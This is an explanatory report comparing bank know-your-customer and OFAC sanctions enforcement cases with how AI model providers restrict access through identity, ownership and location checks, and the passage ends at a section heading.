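# Know-your-customer controls for AI model access and how they are evaded

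## How banks check customers and how AI models are sold

Know-your-customer (KYC) controls are checks that establish who a customer is, both before a business relationship begins and throughout it. They developed in banking because governments rely on banks to notice money laundering and keep sanctioned people out of the financial system. Companies that sell access to AI models have since adopted several of these checks. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, refuse to serve certain countries, companies and people. They enforce these restrictions with identity documents, sanctions lists, ownership rules and checks on where a connection comes from.

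Bank customer checks don't fit AI models in some ways. A bank's customer holds an account at the bank, and the bank can watch the money move. A model provider, the company that runs a model and sells access to it, monitors text, and the person using the model may be a customer of the provider's customer.

### From the first form to the closed account

When a small firm trading in machine parts asks a US bank for an account, the bank first has to identify it. *Customer Identification Program* (2021), part of the shared manual that the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC) publishes for US bank examiners, summarises the rules. Every bank must have a written programme for identifying customers, suited to its size and type of business. A person supplies a name, date of birth, address and identification number, which the bank verifies against a passport or similar document,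 or against outside records. A firm supplies equivalents, such as incorporation papers.

Incorporation papers contain little about the people behind a firm, so the bank also looks for the beneficial owner, the real person who ultimately owns or controls it. FFIEC's *Customer Due Diligence* gives the ownership threshold as 25 percent, whatever the customer's risk, and the bank must also record one person who runs the firm. FFIEC expects the bank to collect details on each of them, including name, date of birth and address. Five partners with 20 percent each would all fall below the threshold, and certain trusts are exempt.

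Until February 2026, banks had to repeat this check each time the same firm opened another account. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) then lifted that requirement. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), banks must still do the check when a firm opens its first account, when they later learn facts that cast doubt on what they were told, and when their own risk procedures call for it.

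Once a bank has a customer's name, it carries out sanctions screening, which compares customers and transactions with lists of prohibited people, entities and places. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) maintains the main US list, the SDN List, which names the people and entities with whom US persons may not deal. FFIEC's *Office of Foreign Assets Control* describes the process. The bank checks a new customer against the lists before opening the account or shortly afterwards, for instance overnight, and allows no transactions except the first deposit until the check is complete. Software looks for variant spellings, and the bank decides whether each possible match is real. When OFAC changes the list, the bank checks its existing customers again.

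If the match is real, the bank must block the property by moving the money into a separate interest-bearing account, where it stays until OFAC licenses its release or lifts the sanctions. If a rule forbids the deal but no blocked person has any interest in the money, the bank rejects the payment instead. It reports either event to OFAC within ten business days. Because screening only checks names against lists, it misses a front man who isn't on one.

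The remaining steps are part of customer due diligence, the wider duty to understand a customer's business, owners and expected activity, and to watch for activity that departs from what was expected. The bank rates the machine-parts firm's risk by the products it uses, the kind of customer it is and where it trades. FFIEC does not prescribe a set of risk categories. The bank also asks riskier customers where their money comes from, what volume of transactions to expect, and who their main buyers and suppliers are. Banks give the same closer scrutiny to foreign correspondent accounts, which one bank holds at another so that its customers can make payments through the other bank.

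The bank then uses the answers as a baseline. If the firm forecast a dozen payments a month from manufacturers but starts receiving hundreds from private individuals, the mismatch is a warning sign. A change of owner, a subpoena or bad press can also prompt a review, though FFIEC does not impose a general duty to update every file on a schedule. If the activity looks suspicious, the bank files a report with FinCEN and may close the account. A customer with a well-made false identity can pass every check when opening the account and still be caught at this stage, because their activity has to keep matching the identity they claimed.

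FFIEC's *Risks Associated with Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing* encourages banks to manage individual customer relationships "rather than declining to provide banking services to entire categories of customers." An AI company that blocks a country is refusing an entire category of customers.

### OFAC and liability without knowledge

Banks and other financial institutions must verify their customers' identities and identify beneficial owners. Sanctions law applies much more widely, to every US citizen and permanent resident anywhere in the world, everyone inside the United States, and every US company, including its foreign branches. An AI company in San Francisco must therefore follow OFAC's sanctions rules as a bank does, but it doesn't have a bank's general duty to verify customers' identities.

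OFAC does not dictate how firms comply, either. In its compliance framework, it "strongly encourages" them to run a sanctions programme based on their own risks, and FFIEC notes that no specific regulation requires one. But the law does require firms to avoid serving prohibited customers. Morrison Foerster's *U.S. Sanctions Enforcement* describes US sanctions as "primarily a strict liability regime", in which the government generally need not show knowledge or intent. A firm that serves a prohibited customer can therefore owe a civil penalty even if it had no idea whom it was serving. In criminal cases, prosecutors must prove wilfulness.

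Morrison Foerster's *OFAC Year-in-Review 2021 Part II* lists a cloud software provider, a virtual currency processor and an online money transmitter among the firms that OFAC penalised in 2021. Many of the firms had not known that their customers, or the end users behind those customers, were in sanctioned places.

Ignorance does affect the size of the penalty. OFAC weighs whether managers knew or had reason to know about the violation and, according to an account of its guidelines on the legal news site JD Supra, whether the company used a business process or structure that shielded it from knowing. If a firm arranges its sales so that it never learns who the end users are, OFAC may count that against it. The range of possible penalties is wide. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *$11.8 Million Penalty for Years-Long Sanctions Violations* describes a settlement over more than 12,000 apparent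 violations in which the company paid about a quarter of one percent of the $5.2 billion statutory maximum.

Lawyers at Morrison Foerster, drawing on OFAC's case against the company Comtech, warn that each firm is responsible for its own compliance regardless of its contracts with others. FFIEC takes the same position on banks that hire a third party to do their screening. Both points are relevant to any AI company that sells through partners.

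### Six routes to a model

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). It could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, partly because of how companies sell models.

The most direct way to use a model is to sign in to the provider's own app. Developers can use the API, the interface through which software sends requests to a model and receives its answers. Large customers often buy through a cloud platform, which offers models from several developers alongside storage and computing. An authorised reseller sells access with the provider's permission. A wrapper is a product, such as a homework helper or legal research tool, that passes its users' requests to another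 company's model. A relay is an unauthorised reseller's server that forwards many users' requests through pooled accounts. In China, people call it a "transfer station".

Contracts differ, particularly for cloud platforms and resellers, but the usual position is as follows.

| Route | Account holder the provider sees | Payment it sees | Network address it sees | Does it see the content? | What it cannot see |
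|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own app | The user | The user's, or an app store's | The user's apparent address | Yes | Who is really typing, and the true location if the connection runs through another country |
| API | The developer | The developer's | The developer's server | Yes | People who use the developer's software |
| Cloud platform | The cloud company, or its customer if the contract provides for that | The cloud company's | Usually the cloud company's | Depends on the contract | Often the customer, and the customer's users |
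| Authorised reseller | The reseller, or a client it names | The reseller's | The reseller's or the client's | Usually | Clients the reseller does not name |
| Wrapper | The wrapper's maker | The maker's | The maker's server | Yes, mixed with the maker's instructions | The end users |
| Relay | Whoever opened the pooled accounts | Whoever funds them | The relay's server | Yes, with many users' requests mixed | The end users, and the relay itself until its traffic gives it away |

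Information about who the user is gets lost with each intermediary, but the text of the request mostly survives because the model cannot answer a question it does not receive. The provider can study that text later only if it keeps a copy. This is one reason Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5, a change it admits hurt it with customers.

One company can occupy several rows at once. Under a partnership with Anthropic, the Indian IT company Tata Consultancy Services will give Claude to 50,000 of its employees in 56 countries and build Claude-powered products for clients in banking, healthcare and government. A request from a Tata engineer and one from a client's clerk may look much alike to Anthropic. The provider also doesn't directly control the whole chain. When Fable 5 came back on July 1, customers regained access through the API, the coding tool Claude Code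 and what *Fable's Return and Fallout* calls "other Anthropic-controlled platforms". That phrase implies that there are also platforms Anthropic does not control.

Banks face a similar problem, and their rules partly allow for it. When a customer gives its bank a batch of domestic electronic payments that is already bundled, FFIEC does not hold the bank responsible for unbundling it to screen each payment. The bank must still know the customer who assembled the batch, and the receiving banks must check their own account holders. For payments leaving the country, the sending bank cannot rely on a foreign bank's screening and must take more care. A wrapper also bundles its users' requests, but no second regulated institution checks the people who receive the answers.

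### Four kinds of prohibition

The statement that an AI company "may not" serve someone can rest on any of four sources of authority, which news reports often fail to distinguish.

Some prohibitions apply to listed persons. The SDN List is the strictest, and it also reaches companies that are not on it, because OFAC's 50 Percent Rule blocks any entity in which blocked persons own 50 percent or more. Other lists restrict less. OFAC's Chinese Military-Industrial Complex programme restricts investment in the companies it covers but does not prohibit all dealings with them. The settlement that Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describe included trades in securities under that programme. The Commerce Department keeps a separate Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies on it.

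Embargoes cover territories, so they apply even to people who are not on any sanctions list. The company in the same settlement had served customers in Iran, Cuba, Syria and the Crimea region of Ukraine. Online firms try to comply by geoblocking, which means refusing service based on where a connection appears to come from. OFAC expects firms to check more than the network address. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *$7.6 Million Penalty Shows Sanctions Dangers for Emerging Technology Companies* stresses using all the location information a firm holds, which could include a billing address or an identity document.

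Export-control orders come from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and apply to a technology wherever it goes. For years they mostly did not cover the use of software over the internet. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that a US company could let foreigners use software on its server without exporting anything, provided they could not download the software and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. The order of June 12 instead treated access to a model through an API as a controlled release and required a licence for any foreign person, wherever they were. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the reach of that requirement "without precedent". It also cites a bill before Congress that would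 give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought BIS lacked it.

The last set of rules is the provider's own terms of service. Because these are private rules, a company can write them more broadly than any statute and change them when it likes. A user who breaks them risks losing the account, but does not break sanctions law by that act alone.

Company terms, more than US sanctions, have restricted access from China. Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) reported that companies based there could not use Anthropic's commercial services even before September 2025. That month Anthropic extended the bar to companies under Chinese control anywhere in the world, including those more than 50 percent owned by firms headquartered in an unsupported region, as its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* explained. The Irish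 broadcaster RTÉ noted at the time that OpenAI's products were also unavailable in China. Dawn's report groups China with Russia, North Korea and Iran, but China, unlike Iran, is not under a US embargo, and a provider that chose to serve ordinary Chinese users would generally have broken no OFAC rule.

Export-control terms add to the confusion. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that China belongs to Country Group D:5, the "arms-embargoed" countries. That label concerns weapons and a range of controlled technology, and it does not put China under an OFAC embargo.

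Lists restrict particular Chinese companies rather than the general public. DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese AI developer, came close to being listed in June 2026. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reported that an interagency panel had approved adding it to the Entity List, but the Trump administration held back to avoid friction with Beijing. By mid-October, according to Zhou (2026) in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, the US government had not put any Chinese model company on that list over distillation (training one model on another's outputs). Even a listing might not have blocked remote access to AI models, because the Entity List restricts exports and BIS had long held that using software remotely was not an export.

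An export-control order applied to users in China for 18 days, from June 12, 2026 until the Commerce Department ended it on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026). Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported the return of global access to Fable 5 the next day. The order changed little on paper for people inside China, since Anthropic's terms already barred them. Its nationality test was new, because Anthropic's terms restrict access based on where a user is and who owns a business. The order therefore also applied to, for example, a Chinese engineer living in California.

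A further rule followed on November 19, 2026. It requires a licence for advanced chips when the exporter knows they will go into a data centre that supplies large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another D:5 country. The rule's references to "remote access" could lead readers to confuse it with the June order, but BIS (2026) describes the rule's subject as "chips and servers". It covers renting the hardware to train a model, but not putting a question to Claude. The rule also removed an earlier control on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. At the end of November 2026, the general bar on users in China again came from company terms, while sanctions and export lists applied to named parties.

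### A few requests or millions

Providers want to keep prohibited users out for two rather different reasons, and a check can serve one well and the other badly.

One aim of identity checks is to help stop a small number of dangerous requests. Fable 5 can help with cyberattacks, and an attacker may need only one working exploit. Anthropic does not expect to refuse every such request. According to its June statement, it aims to make each bypass of the model's safeguards either narrow or very hard to find, and to detect successful bypasses fast enough to shut them down. Identity checks support this by deterring people who do not want to be identified and by making it harder for people whose accounts were closed to return.

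The other aim is to stop bulk extraction, because a company needs a very large number of a model's answers to distil it. Anthropic gave distillation as one reason for the ownership rule of September 2025. Another was the fear that Chinese subsidiaries abroad would build applications for military and intelligence services.

Suppose a check stops 99 of every 100 prohibited requests, each independently of the others. An attacker who needs one answer and can try 100 times has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A developer who needs ten million answers would have to send about a billion requests, so the check largely fails against the attacker but makes the developer's project too expensive. In practice, checks usually apply to accounts rather than single requests, and an account that gets through can send many requests before anyone closes it. However, bulk use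 leaves a pattern that a provider can look for, as a bank looks for payments that do not fit the customer.

There is some evidence that measures to make bulk extraction harder are effective. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported in late November that the Chinese developer Z.AI had fallen behind schedule with its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. An unnamed person familiar with the matter partly blamed increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. This is one anonymous account of one model, and Z.AI released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, the same week. The delay is also hard to attribute to KYC in particular. According to Zhou, the measures Anthropic introduced in October included a restriction on altering a conversation's history, which does not require knowing who the customer is.

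## Location checks at online brokers and crypto firms

Like companies that sell access to AI models, online brokers and cryptocurrency firms never meet their customers, who can connect from anywhere. When OFAC settles with a firm that served people in an embargoed territory, it publishes an account of what went wrong.

Five of these settlements, from 2023 to 2026, cover about 1.7 million "apparent violations", which OFAC's *Economic Sanctions Enforcement Guidelines* define as conduct that is or may be a breach. All but a few hundred concern embargoed territories. Two of the firms had working identity checks and served people in those territories anyway.

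### How TradeStation lost both layers of geoblocking

TradeStation Securities is a Florida brokerage whose customers trade shares, options and futures through desktop, web and mobile software. In March 2026 it agreed to pay $1,110,661 because customers in Iran, Syria and Crimea had made 481 trades between June 21, 2021 and June 15, 2022. According to OFAC (2026), the firm was already running background checks on each applicant's identity and residence, making sure that applicants did not live in an embargoed place, and comparing its existing customers with the SDN List every day.

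TradeStation also had two layers of geoblocking. A firewall refused connections from IP addresses associated with embargoed places, and a third-party tool checked the user's IP address again at each login to the web and mobile platforms. A customer who opened an account while living in Florida and later tried to trade from Tehran should have faced both checks.

The login tool stopped detecting mobile users' locations in April 2018, when TradeStation introduced new software for its mobile platform. The software ran on a server in the United States, and the tool began checking that server's address instead of the user's, so every mobile user appeared to be in the United States. A model provider has the same problem when a wrapper passes on its users' requests, because the provider receives the wrapper's address instead of the user's.

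For three years the firewall blocked connections from Iran, so nobody had reason to notice that the tool behind it would have let them in. On June 21, 2021, an employee switched the firewall off to install an update from the firm's cloud provider and forgot to switch it back on. Web users still had to get past the login tool, but mobile users no longer faced any location check.

TradeStation had two ways of checking whether its firewall was on, and both failed. One was a testing tool, built by an affiliate in 2018, that simulated connections from embargoed places to the firm's own on-site servers. TradeStation later discovered that its internet and cloud providers were blocking these test connections before they reached its systems, so the firewall would have appeared to work even when it was off. The firm stopped using the tool in November 2021 and did not replace it.

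The firm also paid for a service that sent its compliance staff a daily notice of blocked connections. On September 21, 2021, an employee received an email warning that the subscription was about to expire, but neither renewed it nor told the compliance department. The staff then went more than eight months without asking why the notices had stopped. Even with an active subscription, the service reported only connections that geoblocking had stopped, so a customer in Iran who got through would not have appeared in any notice. The only clue would have been a fall in the number of blocked attempts, which staff would have had to read the notices carefully to spot.

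OFAC had sent TradeStation a cautionary letter earlier in 2021 about other faults in its geoblocking, and it counted this against the firm. TradeStation found the new problem itself in June 2022, then arrived at the figure of 481 by reviewing its past transactions and the network addresses associated with them. The firm's records had contained evidence of where these customers were, but no working control used it.

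### Genuine customers in the wrong place

The $11.8 million settlement mentioned earlier was with Interactive Brokers, a Connecticut firm with millions of customers. It covers 12,367 apparent violations of several kinds. According to OFAC (2025), nearly 12,000 of them were trades and transfers made between July 2016 and July 2021 by more than 200 account holders in Iran, Cuba, Syria and Crimea, an average of about 60 each.

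The vast majority of these customers had passed onboarding with information showing that they ordinarily lived in a permitted country. OFAC does not say how much of that information was false. Some customers may have lied, while others may have moved or been travelling, in which case their papers could have been genuine. The embargo applies to services supplied to people in Iran, so a firm can be barred from serving a customer with a genuine German passport and address while that customer is in Tehran. An onboarding check establishes who customers are and where they live when they apply, but it cannot show where they will be when they later use the service.

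In 2018 Interactive Brokers began a sanctions review of its transactions and customer data on its own initiative. Sometimes a network address was enough to place one of these customers in an embargoed territory. In other cases the firm also investigated the customer using business intelligence services and ordinary internet searches. The location violations still continued until July 2021.

Interactive Brokers blocked network addresses throughout the period, but with gaps. A technical bug and other faults let a limited number of users in Iran, Cuba and Syria reach its desktop and mobile applications. The firm did not add Crimea to its list of blocked places until May 2019, although the US embargo on Crimea dates from December 2014. The list then left out addresses linked to Sevastopol, a major Crimean city, for another two years. The firm also relied on introducing brokers, outside firms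 that bring it clients, which had assured it that they would not introduce new clients from Crimea. A model provider that relies on a reseller's promise about its clients is in much the same position.

The remaining few hundred violations mostly involved sanctions lists, restricted securities and limits on new investment in Russia. In some of them, screening software raised a correct alert but staff mishandled it. Staff dismissed one customer's possible match to a person on the SDN List as a false positive, and the firm processed 13 transactions or attempted withdrawals for that customer, worth about $136,000. The software flagged another listed customer in June 2019, but staff took more than a month to block the account, and two transfers totalling about $339,000 went out in that time. OFAC attributed the delay to a lack of resources and the absence of a clear procedure for deciding which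 alerts were urgent.

Interactive Brokers also processed 18 trades in the shares of an irrigation company in Xinjiang. The company fell under the 50 Percent Rule because a sanctioned paramilitary organisation owned at least half of it. The company's name would not have revealed this, and the trades went through because the broker was slow to obtain the ownership information.

### Firms that ignored or undermined their checks

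ShapeShift, a cryptocurrency exchange incorporated in Switzerland and run from Denver, did not use the information it had about where its users were. To trade, a user supplied a wallet address and certified that they owned the assets. OFAC (2025) found that the company had no sanctions compliance programme. It held at least some network addresses, which it conceded were the "only available indicator" of location it collected. From December 2016 to October 2018 it made 17,183 exchanges, worth about $12.6 million, with users in Cuba, Iran, Sudan and Syria. Iran accounted for 98 percent of the exchanges.

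ShapeShift's users had no checks to evade until OFAC sent the company an administrative subpoena, after which it began blocking IP addresses and screening names. OFAC counted the IP address data ShapeShift already held against it, concluding that the company had reason to know where its users were.

Exodus, a financial technology company, makes a software wallet in which customers keep the keys to their cryptocurrency. Between 2017 and 2019, it earned fees when customers traded through outside exchanges connected to the wallet. Its terms of use, which every user had to accept, barred people in embargoed countries, but for much of that period Exodus had no other practical mechanism to keep them out (OFAC, 2025). The company had a legal duty to exclude them regardless of its terms, and it breached the Iran embargo by providing the service.

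Exodus support staff gave help on 254 occasions between October 2017 and January 2019 to users who had said they were in Iran. In spring 2018, one of the exchanges connected to Exodus began blocking Iranian IP addresses, and Iranian users asked Exodus why they could no longer trade. Exodus's chief executive said internally that the exchange was probably complying with US sanctions. On 12 occasions, staff told users that the exchanges barred customers in Iran because of US law, then recommended that they disguise their location.

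Confusion as well as bad faith played a part in this. Exodus staff routinely gave the same advice to users everywhere, for privacy and to solve technical problems. OFAC's *Settlement Agreement* with Exodus adds that the support team consisted mostly of independent contractors, and that the company had not adequately informed or trained its staff about the sanctions clause in its own terms. But the 12 conversations show how an intermediary can defeat another company's check. The exchange relied on the network address that Exodus's software forwarded to decide whom to block, while Exodus knew from the users' own emails that they were in Iran. A reseller of AI access could likewise know things about its customers that the model provider never learns.

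Binance, a Cayman Islands company and the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange by trading volume, settled with OFAC in 2023 over sanctions violations from August 2017 to October 2022. Its software matched buyers and sellers by price and time alone, so it paired customers in the United States with customers in embargoed places. OFAC's *Settlement Agreement* lists 1,667,153 such trades, worth about $706 million. More than 1.2 million involved users in Iran, and only two involved blocked persons.

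For years, customers could open a Binance account and trade with only an email address, according to the Department of Justice's *Binance and CEO Plead Guilty to Federal Charges in $4B Resolution*. Binance began requiring identity information from all customers in August 2021 but let those who had not supplied it keep trading until May 2022. OFAC (2023) calls Binance's sanctions programme a "paper program" and quotes internal messages as evidence. In one, the chief compliance officer described the sanctions clause in the terms of use as "protective language" that the chief executive did not want to enforce.

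Even where Binance had both an identity check and an address check, customers could trade if they passed either one. A customer who logged in from an embargoed territory could trade if their identity documents came from somewhere else. A Binance engineer pointed out that a customer who had failed the identity check could change their apparent address and carry on trading. Suppose an identity check wrongly passes 10 percent of prohibited customers and an address check wrongly passes 20 percent, independently. Requiring customers to pass both would let 2 percent of prohibited customers through (0.1 × 0.2), while accepting either would let 28 percent through (1 − 0.9 × 0.8), more than either check would alone.

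OFAC estimated that Binance's operating income from the trades that broke the embargoes was in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. Its American customers were worth far more to it, generating more than $1.6 billion in profit according to the Justice Department. Binance announced in 2019 that it would block Americans from its main platform and move them to a separate US exchange, but it helped its biggest American traders stay, and its software kept matching them with users in Iran.

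In November 2023 Binance pleaded guilty and agreed to pay the Justice Department $4,316,126,163. Its founder and chief executive, Changpeng Zhao, pleaded guilty to failing to maintain an effective anti-money-laundering programme and resigned. Binance also settled with OFAC for $968,618,825. Its payment to the Justice Department covered all but $70 million of that settlement, which Binance owed the Treasury separately.

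### TradeStation's penalty, step by step

OFAC starts from a base penalty that depends on whether the case is "egregious" and whether the firm reported itself. JD Supra's *Applying OFAC's Sanctions Enforcement* explains that OFAC decides whether a case is egregious mainly by looking at whether the firm acted wilfully or recklessly and whether it was aware of what was happening. OFAC also gives substantial weight to the firm's size and sophistication and the harm done to the sanctions programme.

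OFAC found that TradeStation's case was not egregious and that the firm had reported itself. For such cases, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export and Sanctions Penalties Increased* gives the base penalty as half the value of each transaction, up to a cap. The 481 trades were worth $4,442,645, so the base penalty was $2,221,322. The cap, which was $188,850 per violation in 2025, did not reduce this amount, as the average trade was worth a little over $9,200.

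OFAC then adjusted the base penalty. The aggravating factors were TradeStation's year of neglect after a cautionary letter, the harm to three sanctions programmes and the firm's long experience as an online broker. The mitigating factors were its quick repairs, its cooperation, the small share of its business involved and its revenue of less than $2,000 from the trades. OFAC does not say how much each factor changed the penalty, but together they halved it again, to $1,110,661, or about 25 cents for every dollar traded.

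The same 481 trades could have led to very different base penalties. The main sanctions statute caps the penalty for each violation at twice the value of the transaction or a fixed sum, which OFAC (2025) put at $377,700, whichever is greater. With that figure, the four possible base penalties for TradeStation are roughly as follows.

| | Firm reported itself | Firm did not report itself |
|---|---|---|
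| **Not egregious** | Half the transaction value: $2.2 million (the actual base) | Amounts from a fixed schedule: at least $4.4 million |
| **Egregious** | Half the statutory maximum: at least $90.8 million | The statutory maximum: at least $181.7 million |

Whether OFAC judges a violation egregious therefore affects the penalty much more than whether the company disclosed it. The Exodus case included both egregious and ordinary violations, and OFAC did not credit the company with reporting itself. In calculating the base penalty, OFAC counted the 242 ordinary support conversations at $1,000 each, the lowest amount on the schedule, for a total of $242,000. It counted the 12 egregious ones at the full $377,700 each, for a total of $4,532,400, or 95 percent of the base penalty.

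The schedule also raises penalties for firms with many small transactions, because it rounds each one up. Transactions below $1,000 count as $1,000, and those from $1,000 up to $10,000 count as $10,000. ShapeShift's exchanges averaged about $730, and its base penalty came to $39.5 million, more than three times the total value of its exchanges with users in the embargoed countries. If it had reported itself, the base penalty would have been about $6.3 million.

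When OFAC issued its *Economic Sanctions Enforcement Guidelines* in 2009, it explained that the discount is meant to get firms to report violations it would not otherwise hear about. A firm does not qualify if a third party, such as a bank that blocked the payment, has to report the same violation and does so. In September 2026, OFAC moved its penalty rules to a new part of its regulations. Baker McKenzie describes the change as recording existing practice.

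### Whether the controls would have been cheaper

The final payments differ from the base penalties by very different margins.

| Firm | Apparent violations | Base penalty | Settlement | Settlement as share of base | Settlement per violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TradeStation | 481 | $2.2 million | $1.1 million | 50% | $2,309 |
| Interactive Brokers | 12,367 | $60.1 million | $11.8 million | 20% | $957 |
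| Exodus | 254 | $4.8 million | $3.1 million | 65% | $12,218 |
| ShapeShift | 17,183 | $39.5 million | $0.75 million | 2% | $44 |
| Binance | 1,667,153 | $592 billion | $969 million | 0.2% | $581 |

Exodus paid the most per violation, which fits the weight OFAC gives to whether a firm knew about its violations. ShapeShift paid the least, mainly because it had closed and had little money left. A small firm that expects to have closed before OFAC penalizes it therefore has less to fear than these rules suggest. That could matter for AI resellers, many of which would be easier to shut down and replace than a brokerage.

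TradeStation's settlement was more than 550 times its revenue from the trades. It was also far larger than the cost of the missing controls. OFAC does not give a price for them, but the most important failures were that someone forgot to switch on a firewall and someone forgot to renew a subscription. With a routine check after each software update, the company would have found the firewall problem in June 2021. The problem with the login tool took more work to find, because someone had to realise that the new mobile software had changed which address the tool was checking.

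The financial case for acting early is less clear for Interactive Brokers. The firm told OFAC that it had spent over $10 million on fixing its sanctions controls, nearly as much as the $11.8 million penalty. Compliance Week's *Interactive Brokers to pay $11.8M to settle thousands of U.S. sanction violations* quotes a company statement saying that the settlement reflected its "proactive approach to compliance". A firm that waits until OFAC finds out pays both sums, about $21.8 million, instead of only the $10 million. Based on these costs alone, spending early is worthwhile if the chance of a penalty is above about 46 percent (10 ÷ 21.8).

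That threshold is probably too high, because it leaves out legal fees, years of investigation and damage to the firm's reputation. It also assumes that the same $10 million, spent early, would have prevented every violation. But it suggests why a firm might put off the work if it thought discovery unlikely. Exodus similarly invested millions of dollars in compliance after the events, and $630,000 of its $3.1 million settlement goes to further spending on controls instead of to the Treasury.

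In the TradeStation release, OFAC warns firms against a "set it and forget it" approach. It recommends regular independent audits, tests of whether controls still work after maintenance or an outage, and software that detects when users are disguising their location.

### Customers nobody counted

None of these cases gives a success rate for location checks. Calculating one would require knowing how many people in embargoed places tried to use a service and how many got in. OFAC publishes only a count of those who were eventually found. Interactive Brokers' violations made up less than 0.0001 percent of its trading volume, but that figure mostly reflects how much its permitted customers traded. It would look just as small if every would-be customer in Iran had got in.

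The way investigators found these customers also skews the record. TradeStation and Interactive Brokers identified them from network addresses, and Exodus's users said they were in Iran. Someone who hid their location throughout and gave convincing details at onboarding would not appear in any of these totals. The published cases therefore mostly involve people who made little effort to hide or who slipped up at least once. They are good evidence that firms fail to stop such people, but provide very little evidence about how careful evaders fare. The 12 egregious Exodus conversations are an exception, and OFAC learned about them because the company's staff had put the advice in writing.

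Public cases are also rare. Sidley's *Global Arbitration, Trade and Advocacy Update* (2026) counts 17 OFAC enforcement actions in 2023, 12 in 2024 and 14 in 2025, covering sanctions violations of every kind. Chambers' *Sanctions 2026* (2026) counts five more in 2026 up to the time of writing. In its 2009 guidelines, OFAC estimated that about 125 firms and people would report themselves each year. That figure is old and was a rough forecast for a paperwork estimate, but it suggests that many disclosures end without a published penalty. A case can also end in a cautionary letter, as one involving TradeStation did in 2021. OFAC described that letter publicly in 2026, when it penalised the firm for something else.

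Cases can also take a long time to surface. Exodus received its subpoena in 2018, according to Export Compliance Daily's *OFAC to Fine Digital Assets Firm for Sanctions Violations, Company Says* (2025), and settled more than seven years later. In April 2024 Congress extended the time limit for bringing sanctions cases from five years to ten, and OFAC's *Reporting, Procedures and Penalties Regulations* (2025) describe a matching extension of how long firms must keep records. A location check that failed in 2026 could therefore lead to a penalty as late as 2036. A broker can still use old records to identify accounts to close and transactions to report. A model provider that discovered an old failure could also close the accounts, but the users would already have the model's answers.

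## Danske Bank Estonia and nested correspondent accounts

OFAC's cases against brokers and crypto firms mostly involved companies that dealt directly with their users. But when a US bank handles dollar payments for a foreign bank, the foreign bank deals with the customers and keeps their records. Between 2007 and 2016, the Estonian branch of Danske Bank, Denmark's largest bank, moved about $160 billion through three US banks for customers who lived outside Estonia. The branch did little to check these customers, and Danske misled the US banks about it. The main concern was money laundering, although some payments also raised sanctions questions.

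### One payment and a hidden bank

Suppose an importer in Tallinn owes $50,000 to a supplier in Texas. The importer's bank cannot directly make dollar payments in the United States, so it keeps a correspondent account at a bank in New York. When the importer orders the payment, the Tallinn bank takes the money from the importer's account and sends the New York bank a message with the amount and the names of both parties. The New York bank then takes $50,000 from the Tallinn bank's correspondent account and sends it to the supplier's bank.

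Now suppose a small bank in another country has no account in New York and instead opens one, called a nested account, at the Tallinn bank. The small bank's customers can then send dollars through the Tallinn bank's correspondent account. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements* notes that smaller banks may reach the international financial system this way, so nesting is not in itself a sign of wrongdoing, but it puts the New York bank one step further from the person paying.

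| | What it knows when the Tallinn bank's own customer pays | What it knows when the small bank's customer pays |
|---|---|---|
| Small bank | Not involved | The customer's identity, owners and business |
| Tallinn bank | The customer's identity, owners and business | The small bank, and the customer's name from a message |
| New York bank | The Tallinn bank, and the customer's name from a message | The Tallinn bank, and whatever names it passes on |

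Suppose the small bank's customer is a trading company secretly owned by someone on the SDN List. The 50 Percent Rule blocks the company, so the New York bank must not process its payment. The New York bank checks the Tallinn bank's licence, owners and reputation, and finds nothing wrong. It screens the names in the message, but the company is not on any list. It compares the payment with the Tallinn bank's usual business, and $50,000 for machinery looks ordinary. Every check has worked as designed, and the payment goes through. Only the small bank could have found the owner, and the New York bank may not know the small bank exists.

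### Danske's non-resident customers

When Danske bought the Finnish bank Sampo in 2007, it acquired an Estonian business that served companies and individuals outside Estonia, including in Russia. These customers generated more than half of the Estonian branch's profits over its lifetime, according to the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which Danske accepted as true when it pleaded guilty in 2022. In 2011 the branch held 0.5 percent of Danske's assets but earned 11 percent of its profits, as the New York Department of Financial Services (2020) found in an order against Deutsche Bank, which handled dollar payments for the branch.

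The branch attracted these customers by asking few questions. Its staff opened accounts for companies they knew were shells, which have no real business and hide their owners. Sometimes they created the shells themselves for a "consulting fee". Representatives in Russia and other countries could open accounts without sending the paperwork to Estonia.

Some of the customers were unregulated financial intermediaries, which sent payments through their accounts for third parties unknown to the branch. This had the same effect as nesting, although the intermediaries were not banks. In 2013 a Danske compliance executive warned that if an intermediary did not check its own customers thoroughly, Danske could not have adequate information about the payments. The Justice Department does not say how much of the $160 billion came through intermediaries and how much from shell companies that banked with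 the branch directly. In both cases, the name a US bank saw would have revealed little about whose money was moving.

### What the US banks asked and what Danske told them

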